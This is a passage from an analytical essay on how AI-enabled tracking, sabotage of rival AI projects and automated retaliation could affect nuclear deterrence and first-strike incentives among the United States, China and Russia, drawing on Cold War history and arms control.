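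Other studies support parts of this explanation. *Missile Defense and the Strategic Relationship* (Zhao and Stefanovich, 2023) also found that American missile defence worries China most. CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023) found that many Chinese authors once thought a small stockpile was enough, but that recent writings treat precise conventional weapons and missile defences as able to undermine a nuclear deterrent. Before the silo fields appeared, the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge wrote for Brookings (2019) that China seemed mainly to be making its force more survivable. She thought this worried Washington largely because it would reduce America's ability to limit damage.

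Silos can help a country that fears a first strike because they use up an attacker's warheads, even though satellites can easily find them. Attacking China's 320 new silos with two warheads each would take 640 warheads, and attacking its 132 intercontinental mobile launchers with four each would take another 528. That would leave the United States only about 200 of the roughly 1,370 warheads on its deployed missiles to deter Russia. With launch on warning, China might also be able to fire its silo-based missiles before they were hit.

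Some American officials and analysts think China wants parity with the United States. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes a view that China could reach it in four or five years. That timeline is doubtful. The United States has about 1,670 warheads on missiles or at bomber bases, and China would have to add about 210 a year to match that in five years. It has added fewer than 50 a year since 2019, and the Pentagon's projection of 1,000 by 2030 implies about 95 a year. Parity looks closer if one counts launchers. China already has 475 for intercontinental missiles, and the United States has 450. But many of China's silos may be empty, as 50 of the American ones are.

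Others think China is preparing to coerce its neighbours or fight a limited nuclear war. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, cites Chinese work on tactical nuclear weapons and threats in state-affiliated media against Japan over its support for Taiwan. Tactical weapons are hard to explain as a way to survive an American first strike. However, Zhang notes that after the 1969 border clashes with the Soviet Union, the Chinese military proposed such weapons to deter an invasion. China's interest in them therefore needn't mean it plans to use them to attack.

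China may also want status. In a 2024 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Tong Zhao argued that political motives matter more than technical military ones, and that Chinese leaders hope a larger arsenal will make Washington treat China as an equal and stop resisting its rise.

Fear for survival seems the best single explanation for China's nuclear buildup, because it accounts for the silos, the mobile missiles and the move towards launch on warning. It explains tactical weapons less well, and there is little public evidence of what Xi thinks. Fear can also coexist with a desire for parity or coercive power, since a force that is safe from attack makes nuclear threats more credible. If fear drives the buildup, American restraint could slow it, but restraint would do little if China were pursuing those other aims. If China kept building once its force was clearly secure, that would suggest motives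 beyond fear. Better American tracking would make that test less useful, because Beijing might never feel secure.

### Responses that AI might add

If a network of satellites and software can track launchers, a state that fears a first strike can attack the network. It could jam or destroy the satellites, break into the ground stations or cut the links between them. It would have to do this before the first strike, without being sure one was coming. The United States would also use some of those satellites in a conventional war or to warn of missile launches, so it might think an attack on them was the start of a nuclear attack. And if Washington expected to lose the satellites early, it would have a reason to use their data while it still could. Both sides would then be under more pressure to strike first.

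Some anti-satellite weapons are also very hard to limit to one country's satellites. Carnegie Corporation reports that American intelligence officials believe Russia is developing a nuclear weapon for use in space, which a defence official said could threaten every country's satellites. China would lose much if such a weapon were used, because it too depends heavily on satellites.

Another option is to sabotage the rival's AI projects before they produce anything dangerous. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang developed this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and called it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They expect a state to disable any rival project that threatens to give its owner decisive superiority, starting with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, escalating to bombing data centres.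 If every major power expects this, none should race for dominance.

Critics such as the forecaster Peter Wildeford doubt that MAIM would work as nuclear deterrence does. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody has defined how advanced an AI project must be to justify sabotage, and a rival may not be able to see how advanced it is. A state also can't know whether sabotage will delay the project by years or weeks. A more basic difference is that nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, whereas this sabotage would come before one, so it is closer to a preventive strike. If a state bombed data centres because it feared losing its second-strike force, it might start the war it was trying to avoid.

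Sabotage would be most useful in the scenario Pimpale describes, in which large AI systems design cheaper interceptors and sensors for years before anyone builds them in quantity. It would be much less useful against a program that picks out launchers in radar images, because such a program could probably run on far fewer chips, and its owner could keep copies in many places.

A state could also automate retaliation. Perimeter kept a human in the final step, but a government that feared losing its leaders within minutes might remove that person. Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued that the United States needs a dead hand of its own.

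Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried that a state would use automation to make threats. A threat to start a nuclear war is usually hard to believe because carrying it out would invite retaliation, but it may be easier to believe if a machine will carry it out. They tested this with British members of parliament and the general public, in a scenario where Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that helped it. When Russia had automated the threat, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

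The experiment is good evidence that automation could make a threat more persuasive, but only if people believe the system is automatic. A real government would have to prove that it couldn't switch the system off, and its rivals would suspect a bluff. Automation also faces political barriers. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* recounts that Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to initiate a nuclear launch, and that Congress has called for keeping a human in the loop. The article argues that launching nuclear weapons will always be a political decision, but this is limited reassurance because building an automatic system in advance is also a political decision. Perimeter shows that a government afraid enough of decapitation may come close to building one.

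### What restraint achieved

Both superpowers also tried to reduce the danger by agreement. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 prohibited nationwide missile defences, and a 1974 amendment limited each country to a single site with 100 interceptors. An attacker therefore could not rely on defences to stop the missiles that survived its first strike. If a strike destroyed 90 percent of 2,000 Soviet warheads, 200 would remain, and 100 interceptors could stop at most half of them. Each side could also see whether the other was complying, because a nationwide defence needs large radars that take years to build.

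The treaty didn't stop the Soviet buildup. An agreement signed at the same time froze the number of missile launchers but not the warheads on each, so both sides added warheads. Harold Brown, who had overseen Kent's study and later became defence secretary, complained that Moscow kept building whether the United States built or cut. Supporters of the treaty can argue that the Soviet Union would have built even more against a large American defence, but nobody can test this. We can say confidently only that the treaty removed one of the Soviet planners' fears.

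Later agreements dealt more directly with the weapons that made a first strike attractive. The 1991 START treaty halved the number of SS-18s. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, under its own counting rules, and allowed inspections. These limits also made counterforce harder, because an attacker that wanted to put two or more warheads on every target had fewer to use.

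The arms control system then broke down. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and is now building Golden Dome. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Perry World House blames mainly the war in Ukraine and American worries about whether the US arsenal was large enough to deal with China's buildup. Zhang (2026) points out in *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen* that the largest arsenals have no limits for the first time in half a century. Washington could now load more warheads onto its existing missiles, which would make it easier to target China while holding enough back for Russia. Schneider, who favours a stronger American force, complained in July that Washington had not yet increased its deployed weapons.

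The leaders of China, Russia and the United States reaffirmed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They set no limits, but they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). President Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China has less reason to accept one because its arsenal is much smaller. Zhao thinks an arms control agreement with China is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

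### Could states agree to limit tracking?

Cold War treaties limited things that satellites and inspectors could count. A limit on tracking would have to cover software, which a state can copy and hide, and images that it also collects for other reasons. States use the same satellites to look for mobile launchers and to count them, so a ban on watching launchers would make other limits harder to verify.

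START partly avoided that conflict. It gave Washington the right to ask Moscow to display the mobile launchers at a chosen base so satellites could count them. The United States learned how many launchers there were without learning where they would hide in a crisis. A new treaty could do the same, but it couldn't stop a state from looking for the launchers once they left the base.

Gottemoeller proposes several ways to protect second-strike forces by agreement. States could promise not to target these forces, an arrangement she calls a sanctuary. They could exchange information about the forces, improve communication between leaders and even discuss measures to make the forces more survivable. They could also limit particular technologies or weapons. She accepts that hardware limits will not be enough when software matters so much, though she expects better sensors and data analysis to also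 help with verification.

A sanctuary that rested only on a promise would be hard to trust, because a state can change its targets in minutes. A visible restriction, such as a rule keeping attack submarines out of the waters where missile submarines patrol, would be more credible because the defender could at least look for intruders.

Gottemoeller also says it might be stabilising if all the nuclear powers lost the ability to hide their forces at about the same time. Schelling's argument suggests the opposite. Mutual vulnerability is stabilising when cities are vulnerable, because neither side can gain by attacking, but when weapons are vulnerable on both sides, each gains by striking first. Gottemoeller expects that every force would have to stand on high alert if forces could no longer hide.

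Other proposals focus on AI's role in nuclear command. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes a plan to ban interference with nuclear systems, require human control over major cyberattacks and set up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) suggests technical "firebreaks" to stop AI systems from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation, and moving away from plans for prompt retaliation. These steps could make an accidental war less likely, and the ban would also restrict some forms of sabotage, but none of them would stop a state from using AI to search for launchers.

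Perry World House doubts that anyone can adapt the Cold War treaties to three major nuclear powers, and in November 2026 it proposed looking for smaller agreements where AI and nuclear weapons meet. Critics object that AI changes too fast for agreements to last. Perry World House replies that armed forces can absorb AI only slowly, and that this matters more than how fast the technology changes. The reply is convincing for changes in how a state commands its nuclear forces, but weaker for tracking, because an organisation that already uses a target-finding program can adopt a better version quickly. Perry World House says Horowitz and the political scientist Fiona Cunningham will lead the project, which aims to develop measures that Beijing might accept.

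The country that leads in AI may see little reason to agree to any of this. In the 1970s and 1980s the Soviet Union proposed zones in which neither side would hunt missile submarines. The United States, which was better at hunting submarines, didn't accept. Gottemoeller wants negotiations, but she also insists that the United States must not fall behind in the technology race. A government that followed that advice and got well ahead might lose interest in negotiating.

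The ABM Treaty is the main counterexample, because the United States gave up a missile defence that it had the money and technology to start building. But its own studies suggested that Moscow could overwhelm the system for less than the system would cost. A state that led in AI might make a similar choice if it expected its rival to catch up soon, or to respond with launch on warning and automated retaliation. If AI made it cheaper to threaten nuclear forces than to protect them, the cost argument that helped persuade Washington in 1972 would no longer apply.

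## Why did the United States keep pursuing counterforce, and would AI renew the temptation?

The United States gave up nationwide missile defence in 1972, but it kept improving its ability to attack Soviet nuclear weapons. The 1974 revision of its war plans and Presidential Directive 59 in 1980 both concentrated on military targets. Yet James Schlesinger, the defence secretary behind the 1974 revision, argued that the United States had no hope of disarming the Soviet Union. Eight Soviet intercontinental missiles had been enough to make Kennedy doubt a first strike during the Berlin crisis of 1961, and the Soviet Union eventually had more than 10,000 strategic warheads.

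Whether AI would renew the temptation depends partly on why officials kept pursuing counterforce. If they were reassuring allies or defending budgets, they had grounds to pursue it whether or not it worked well. If they were betting that technology would eventually make it work, AI could look like the technology they were waiting for.

### Why officials persisted

The documents give most support to protecting allies as the motive for counterforce. Lieber and Press (2016) note in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* that by the mid-1960s NATO knew it could no longer win a nuclear war. It still planned to use nuclear weapons first, because it thought the Soviet bloc's conventional forces were overwhelming. But a threat to destroy Soviet cities in defence of West Germany was hard to believe, since the Soviet Union would then destroy American ones.

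Limited strikes were meant to solve this problem. The 1974 directive told planners to seek an early end to a war "at the lowest level of conflict feasible", according to the Alexander Hamilton Society's *The Lost Logic of Limited Nuclear Options*. The United States would hit a few targets and leave others intact as hostages, to give Moscow a reason to stop. This explains why presidents wanted smaller options, but not why the United States wanted to threaten so much of the Soviet nuclear force.

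Officials also wanted to save lives if deterrence failed. Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, told President Johnson that the Soviets would "lose their deterrent" if a first strike and missile defences could cut American deaths from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million. Clifford was probably wrong about deterrence, since it is hard to think of anything a president would do if it meant 40 million deaths but not if it meant 120 million. But the lower death toll is obviously better once a war has started.

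Some strategists hoped that counterforce would help in a crisis short of war. They saw a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks, which the side willing to run the greater risk would win. As a rough rule:

highest acceptable chance of war = value of what is at stake ÷ losses in a war

Suppose a president would accept an expected loss of 1 million American lives to defend an ally. If a nuclear war would kill 100 million Americans, the president could run a 1 percent risk of it. If counterforce halved the death toll, the president could run a 2 percent risk, and an opponent who knew this might back down first.

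Another explanation is that officials didn't think the stalemate would last. Milne found that both superpowers kept trying to escape it by building new forces or changing their strategies. In his 2020 book *The Revolution That Failed*, Brendan Green argued that the United States sought nuclear superiority in the later Cold War, and Lieber and Press have argued that states compete because a stalemate can be broken. American success in following Soviet submarines shows that the hope of breaking the stalemate had some basis.

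In their review of Lieber and Press's book *The myth of the nuclear revolution*, Craig and Amadae (2021) object that a policy can last for decades without being sensible. The United States refused to recognise communist China for thirty years and treated South Vietnam's survival as vital for about twenty, then abandoned both positions. They also argue that the turn to planning for victory in the 1970s came from political choices in Washington, not new Soviet capabilities.

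Military interests were probably strongest in the 1950s. In *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority-Brinkmanship Theory*, McGinnis-Welsh describes what the historian David Rosenberg called "bootstrapping". The Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force and later the land-based missiles, used its own estimates of growing Soviet strength to justify more weapons. Better weapons led to longer target lists, which required more weapons. President Eisenhower eventually realised that his attempt to set limits had failed.

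The bureaucratic explanation also fits the Pentagon's budgets of the early 1960s, when the justification for the missiles changed much more than their number. It explains the 1974 revision less well, because its chief advocate, Schlesinger, was a civilian. Craig and Amadae concede that it is very difficult to prove that bureaucratic interests drove the policy. Their stronger point is that military planners prepared to win a nuclear war, while presidents made major concessions over Berlin and Cuba to avoid one, even though the United States was far ahead.

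The law now gives the United States another reason to pursue counterforce, one that McNamara's generation worried about less. American policy forbids deliberately targeting civilians, so every nuclear plan must aim at military targets, many of them nuclear forces. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, estimate that an arsenal of 1,000 weapons might be enough to guarantee that 100 survive to hit cities. Retaliating against hundreds of hardened military sites takes many more. The United States therefore buys much of what it would need for a first strike even if it plans only to retaliate.

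### Was the policy illogical?

In a conventional war, an army that destroys more of the enemy's forces is usually better able to protect its own country. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* that this stops being true once both sides can destroy each other's cities whatever happens on the battlefield. Deterrence then depends on having enough weapons to destroy the other side's cities, which he called "an absolute, not a relative" capability.

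McNamara's analysts calculated that 200 one-megaton warheads could kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. A similar calculation for the United States puts the number needed to kill a fifth of the population at only 40, partly because it includes deaths from fire. A first strike that cut the Soviet force from 2,000 one-megaton warheads to 1,000 would therefore do little to protect American cities. Charles Glaser, another political scientist, applied this logic to each of the arguments for counterforce. He pointed out that a limited strike works by threatening something the opponent values for its own sake. Attacking missile silos does this badly, and may convince the opponent that a disarming strike has begun.

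Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, took the opposite view in a symposium published as *The Rejection of Intentional Population Targeting for "Tripolar" Deterrence* (Trachtenberg, 2024). He argued that the opponent decides what deters it, and that studies since the 1960s had found that Moscow valued its military forces and political control most. That is a good reason to threaten them, but it doesn't show that destroying some of Moscow's missiles would save American cities.

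Payne also called the fear of crisis instability illogical. He compared starting a nuclear war for fear of an American attack to jumping off a cliff for fear of being pushed. The comparison works if the state can safely wait, but not if its leaders are convinced that an attack is coming, as in Schelling's story of the burglar.

Jervis's logic is sound if each side can always retaliate on a huge scale. Soviet officials were much less sure of this than he was, and the assumption is even weaker for a country with a few hundred warheads. AI that found most of an opponent's launchers would directly undermine that assumption.

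### Does nuclear superiority win crises?

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig tested the bargaining argument by comparing 52 pairs of states in nuclear crises. He found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win, even after he allowed for conventional strength.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) seemed to find the opposite in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, published in the same journal issue. They examined more than 200 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force another state to change its behaviour, and found that nuclear states were no more likely than others to get what they demanded.

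Kroenig studied whether having more weapons helps in a nuclear crisis, while Sechser and Fuhrmann studied whether having any helps a state make demands. On the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Sechser and Fuhrmann listed American threats that had failed despite nuclear superiority, including those against Panama, Iraq, Afghanistan and Serbia. None of those countries had nuclear weapons, and few people would have expected Washington to use its own against them. The list is therefore weak evidence about a crisis between the United States and China.

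Kroenig's result has problems too. He measured superiority by counting each side's whole stockpile, but many of those weapons weren't ready to use. David Logan re-examined the data and pointed out that the United States had 11,232 strategic warheads in 1966 but had loaded barely half of them on missiles and bombers. According to McGinnis-Welsh, when Logan reworked the models, superiority no longer had a significant effect on who won. Fifty-two pairs is also a small sample, and it is less informative than its size suggests because one crisis can supply several pairs.

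Both studies have trouble accounting for disputes that never become crises. Suppose a stronger state has ten disputes. In six, the weaker state gives way before anyone makes a threat. The four that become crises involve the most determined opponents, and the stronger state wins only one. A researcher who counts only crises will report a 25 percent success rate, although the stronger state got its way in seven of the ten disputes. Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that neither camp has dealt with this problem properly.

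The selection problem could hide a real advantage, but it doesn't prove that one exists. Kroenig has pointed out that no nuclear-armed state has made a military threat of this kind against one with a larger arsenal. He thinks the larger arsenals deterred the weaker states, but those states may also have had few occasions when they wanted to make such a threat.

Nuclear threats are hard to count. *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book, notes that states making demands have rarely issued explicit ones. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that nuclear superiority matters mainly to conventionally weak states facing coercion, and that such states often use nuclear threats only as a last resort.

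This is thin evidence for an expensive and risky policy, though it doesn't rule out some advantage. American officers may hear mostly one side of the debate. McGinnis-Welsh, an Air Force major, complains that his service's official reading list featured Kroenig's book on nuclear superiority but no book arguing against it.

### The dispute over China

Glaser and Fetter (2016) made the best-known case against damage limitation towards China in *Should the United States Reject MAD?* They first gave a range for how much damage the United States would have to avoid to make the effort worthwhile. At the low end, ten Chinese warheads would hit ten cities, which together with their suburbs produce more than a third of American economic output. At the high end, China would deliver 40 "equivalent megatons", a measure of the area that weapons can devastate, and kill about a fifth of the American population.

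China then had about 45 missiles that could reach American cities, and 25 of them were mobile. Glaser and Fetter expected an American attack to destroy the missiles in silos but not the mobile ones. Their estimate continued as follows:

1. About 80 percent of the 25 mobile missiles launch successfully, which leaves 20.
2. The United States fires two interceptors at each, and each interceptor has a 30 percent chance of success.
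3. A warhead gets past both with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent, so about ten arrive.

By using decoys and attacking American radars, China could get most of the 20 through. The United States could therefore avoid the high level of damage but not the low one. Glaser and Fetter expected it to lose even this ability as China approached 100 mobile missiles around 2030. China already has 132 mobile intercontinental launchers.

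The same method shows what AI would have to achieve now. Those launchers have about 188 warheads. I assume that each warhead yields 300 kilotons, 80 percent work, missile defence stops none, and the United States has somehow dealt with every silo and submarine. The United States would then have to destroy about 40 percent of the mobile force before launch to keep the damage below 40 equivalent megatons, and about 93 percent to let no more than ten warheads through. If a tracking system helped it find and destroy half the launchers, it would meet the first standard, but about 75 warheads would still land on American cities.

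Glaser and Fetter mainly objected that damage limitation would bring little benefit even if it were possible. They thought American and Japanese conventional forces could already deter an attack on Japan. Taiwan was harder to defend, but they considered it a secondary American interest and a core Chinese one, so China would accept more risk over it. Threatening China's missiles would also worsen relations and give both countries reasons to use nuclear weapons early.

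Green and Long replied in *Correspondence* (2017), a published exchange of letters. They accused Glaser and Fetter of considering China's countermeasures but not how the United States could respond to them. Glaser and Fetter had also left out stealth drones and ground sensors. Green and Long expected these to become more useful as the United States automated its analysis of their data, an argument that AI has strengthened since 2017.

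Glaser and Fetter accepted that a crisis over Taiwan would test each side's willingness to run risks as well as its conventional strength. They also accepted that damage limitation could help the United States there even if it might fail, because China would only have to believe that Washington was more willing to gamble. But they expected the effect to be small, since the United States would still have so much to lose.

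In the same exchange, Kroenig rejected the idea of a threshold. He wrote that any president would want to save millions of lives, even if millions of others died. He proposed that the United States accept China's ability to retaliate but keep a larger arsenal and some ability to limit damage.

Glaser and Fetter answered that trying to limit damage might cost hundreds of billions of dollars a decade and make war more likely. The added risk of war can outweigh a large saving in lives. If damage limitation cut American deaths in a nuclear war from 100 million to 60 million, but pursuing it raised the chance of war by more than two thirds, expected deaths would rise. Nobody can measure the chance of war accurately enough to settle the argument, but Kroenig is wrong to treat the saving as free of risk.

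Green and Long's best answer was that restraint might not reassure China, since the United States would buy many of the same sensors for conventional war. The same problem applies to target-finding software, which is also useful in conventional war.

### What Washington says now

American policy may be moving towards Glaser and Fetter's position, though for different reasons. For years Washington refused Chinese requests to acknowledge that the two countries were vulnerable to each other. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, came close to doing so when he said "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) describes a nuclear strategy review that Colby was leading with Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command. NBC News reported that the review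 would put less emphasis on damage limitation.

Colby and Correll wanted more options for limited nuclear war instead. Colby had warned in a May speech, published as *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy* (Colby, 2026), against assuming that the United States would be more resolved than its opponent, especially in a war close to the opponent's territory. His approach to protecting allies therefore resembles Schlesinger's in 1974, but without the large counterforce capability behind it.

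The change is far from settled. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports alarm in Congress among supporters of nuclear superiority, who think limited threats are credible only if the United States would also fare better than its opponent in a larger war. Congress has already funded the reopening of missile tubes on submarines and told the Pentagon to plan to put more warheads on land-based missiles. Others object to the limited options. *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators urged the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, in late November to drop the plans.

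AI could also reverse the move away from damage limitation. American forces will soon be too small to meet the old damage-limitation requirements against a growing Chinese arsenal, which makes this a convenient time to relax them. If officials are giving up damage limitation because they can't achieve it, an AI system that found Chinese launchers would remove their reason for giving it up.

### Why AI could make counterforce attractive again

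Lieber and Press argue that disarming strikes have become more feasible because of better weapons and sensors and also because of smaller arsenals, which leave an attacker fewer weapons to find. North Korea's arsenal is still small enough for this to be a serious worry. China's is growing each year, so AI would have to improve faster than the arsenal grows to make a disarming strike more feasible.

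Conventional weapons could make an attack easier to order, because a president wouldn't have to break the tradition of not using nuclear weapons. Lieber and Press doubt that conventional weapons would be good enough. The largest American conventional bomb explodes with the force of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, and the smallest American nuclear weapon with about 300 tons. Blast radius grows with the cube root of explosive power, so the nuclear weapon can miss by about four times as much and still destroy its target. AI might help a conventional missile stay accurate when the enemy jams its navigation, which would partly make up for its smaller blast. But any enemy missiles that survived the attack would still carry nuclear warheads.

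Accurate, low-yield nuclear weapons could allow a nuclear first strike that kills relatively few people, an option Cold War planners didn't have. By the same cube-root rule, an attacker that halves its miss distance can cut the yield to an eighth and keep the same chance of destroying the target. If it misses by a tenth as much, it can cut the yield from 300 kilotons to 300 tons. A small weapon can also explode high enough to keep its fireball off the ground, so it throws up much less radioactive soil. Lieber and Press think such attacks could produce virtually no fallout.

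AI matters here because low-yield strikes on mobile missiles would depend on nearly continuous tracking. The miss distance includes any error in the target's location, and that error grows quickly once a moving launcher is out of sight.

The promise of fewer civilian deaths is much weaker against a major power. In 2023 Lieber and Press themselves wrote that many Russian and Chinese military targets are in cities, and that many others require explosions at ground level, which spread fallout widely. They concluded that aiming only at military targets would do little or nothing to reduce civilian deaths in a major nuclear war. Payne replied that critics assume an unrestrained attack, whereas the Pentagon must follow legal limits on harm to civilians. Those limits would surely save some lives, but they wouldn't change the location of targets such as command posts in Beijing.

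### Would fewer deaths make a first strike more likely?

Whether the prospect of killing fewer people would make leaders more willing to attack depends on what has been stopping them. Kennedy worried about missiles that would survive an attack and hit the United States, and Bundy wrote about losing one's own cities. A low-yield attack reduces that danger only if it also destroys more of the opponent's weapons. A lower Chinese death toll would therefore probably make only a small difference to an American president considering an attack on China.

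It could matter more against North Korea. If a president thought missile defences would stop the few missiles that survived a US strike, the main restraint might be the prospect of killing huge numbers of Koreans and spreading fallout over allies. John Harvey, another former Pentagon official at Payne's symposium, said the United States could carry out a disarming strike against some countries, though presumably not Russia, and should plan for one.

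Historical evidence suggests that the death toll isn't the only barrier. The United States has had low-yield weapons for decades and has never used one, even against countries that couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons. But it has rarely faced an enemy whose nuclear weapons it urgently wanted to destroy, so the record is weak evidence about what it would do in that case, which matters most.

A less deadly attack might also tempt leaders by raising their hopes that the survivors would not retaliate. Lieber and Press see a benefit even before an attack, because an enemy leader who believes the threat might accept exile instead of escalating. He might instead launch before the attack arrives.

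Making each strike less deadly could therefore still increase total deaths if it made strikes more common. Suppose a strike with large weapons would kill 2 million people, and a strike with small ones would kill 20,000. Either strike carries a 5 percent chance of retaliation that kills 10 million, which adds 500,000 deaths on average. The expected totals are then 2.5 million and 520,000, so the direct toll falls a hundredfold but the expected toll falls only about fivefold. If leaders became more than five times as likely to order a strike because it looked cleaner, more people would die on average.

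## Would a large lead in AI make the Cold War a poor guide?

During the Cold War, new weapons arrived slowly enough that a state that feared a disarming strike usually had years to adapt. New missiles needed flight tests that the other side could watch, and a force big enough to disarm an opponent took a long time to build. The blog post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that if the United States had acquired fully developed intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear-powered submarines, Washington would have been strongly tempted to strike first.

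If AI made military research much faster, a state that fell behind in hiding its nuclear forces might not have time to recover. The Cold War would then be a poor guide, because states that fell behind in this way during it could usually recover.

### Research speed and procurement time

In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, reaching a level otherwise expected around 2130. The US Navy would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia missile submarines, but the science would already be fifty years ahead of the level planners had expected by the time that submarine retired.

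The scenario is an illustration, and Pruet and colleagues avoid predicting dates. It also makes the danger look greater than a tenfold speed-up would justify. A century of research need not bring a proportionate gain in range, since a submarine's magnetic signal fades so steeply with distance. And AI can't speed up every part of research equally:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of the work AI can't speed up + remaining share ÷ speed-up of that share)

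Suppose sea trials and other physical experiments take up 30 percent of the time, and AI does everything else ten times faster. The overall speed-up is then 2.7, so the 2030s would bring 27 years of progress instead of 100. Even if AI did its part instantly, they would bring only 33. Twenty-seven years of progress would still be a serious problem for the navy, because by 2040 it would face sensors it hadn't expected until 2057, when the last Columbia submarine would have decades of service left.

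Faster research doesn't necessarily give the hider less warning, though. How long the hider is exposed depends on two things:

period of exposure = time the hider needs to respond − warning time

The warning time is the period between when the hider notices the new system and when the system is ready. In the illustrative table below, a seeker working at the Cold War pace spends 10 years on research in secret, then 8 years on testing and production that the hider can see. The hider needs 1 year to introduce decoys and new routines, 5 years to add missiles, or 12 years to build a new class of submarine.

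| Seeker's project | Warning time | Exposure if decoys and new routines are enough | Exposure if the hider needs more missiles | Exposure if it needs new submarines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold War pace | 8 years | None | None | 4 years |
| Research ten times faster | 8 years | None | None | 4 years |
| Research ten times faster, testing and production twice as fast | 4 years | None | 1 year | 8 years |
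| New software for existing sensors, which the hider discovers after 2 years | None | 3 years | 7 years | 14 years |

Making research ten times faster brings the new system forward from year 18 to year 9, but the hider gets the same warning because it never saw the research. Faster production is worse for the hider. A software upgrade is worst, because rivals may not notice it, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours.

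Faster research also shortens the time between generations of sensors. At the Cold War pace in the table, a submarine that serves for 40 years faces about two new generations. If research takes one year and testing and production take four, it faces eight. Its designers can't plan for all eight, so the navy would have to rely more on things it can change during the submarine's life, such as decoys and patrol routes.

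### Could a leader solve several problems at once?

Pimpale makes the most detailed case that a large lead in AI could make the Cold War a poor guide. In his account, the attacker has to delay the opponent's launch on warning, find nearly all its hidden forces, and intercept whatever survives. The United States made progress on some of these tasks during the Cold War, but never on all three together. Pimpale thinks a country with a big enough lead in AI could accomplish all three in two to five years.

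He considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible version. Mobile launchers would be in their garrisons and most submarines in port, so the attacker would have to find only a few at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the opponent's coast could arrive in under 10 minutes. He expects the opponent's leaders to need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response, and cyberattacks could delay that response further.

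Solving these problems together is much more powerful than solving any one of them. Suppose the opponent has 600 warheads. The strike destroys 95 percent, interference with communications stops half of the rest from launching, and missile defence intercepts 80 percent of those that do launch:

600 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 3 warheads arrive

But shortfalls multiply too, so an attacker that is slightly too optimistic about each part of the plan could badly underestimate how many warheads will arrive. If the strike destroys 90 percent, interference stops a quarter of the rest and missile defence intercepts 60 percent of what remains, 18 warheads arrive instead of 3.

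Pimpale concedes that much of what workers know about making things reliably is tacit, learned by doing, and that AI may not be able to automate it. He also concedes that interceptors in orbit would be hard to disguise, that the attack would need many people to coordinate without a leak, and that the defender would be dispersing and hardening its forces in the meantime. He concludes that the speed of deployment matters most. The lower end of his estimate, two years, looks too short, because he allows three to five years just to build the missile defences. Two years would be enough only if the attacker had started building them before it had the lead, or was prepared to do without them.

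Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less sure. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts that superintelligent AI will find an adversary's nuclear weapons with new sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib think he could be right, but point out that nuclear weapons use old and fairly simple technology and aren't connected to a network that an attacker could hack. The systems that carry launch orders may be more vulnerable. They also warn against both underrating what AI could change and assuming that a sufficiently advanced AI could do anything.

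The defender might also find ways to retaliate without missiles. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a desperate state could threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which no missile defence could prevent. The threat would be hard to believe because carrying it out would be appalling, but an attacker couldn't completely rule it out.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that states without advanced AI will eventually lose their independence, even if they have nuclear weapons. But it expresses little confidence that finding and destroying weapons would be enough by itself, and its answer to whether the United States could overcome China's deterrent is "probably not." While its existing weapons still deter an attack, China could use its own AI industry to protect its next generation of weapons. Russia has a much larger arsenal but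 little ability to compete in AI, and the paper expects its economy to fall hopelessly behind. Smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm.

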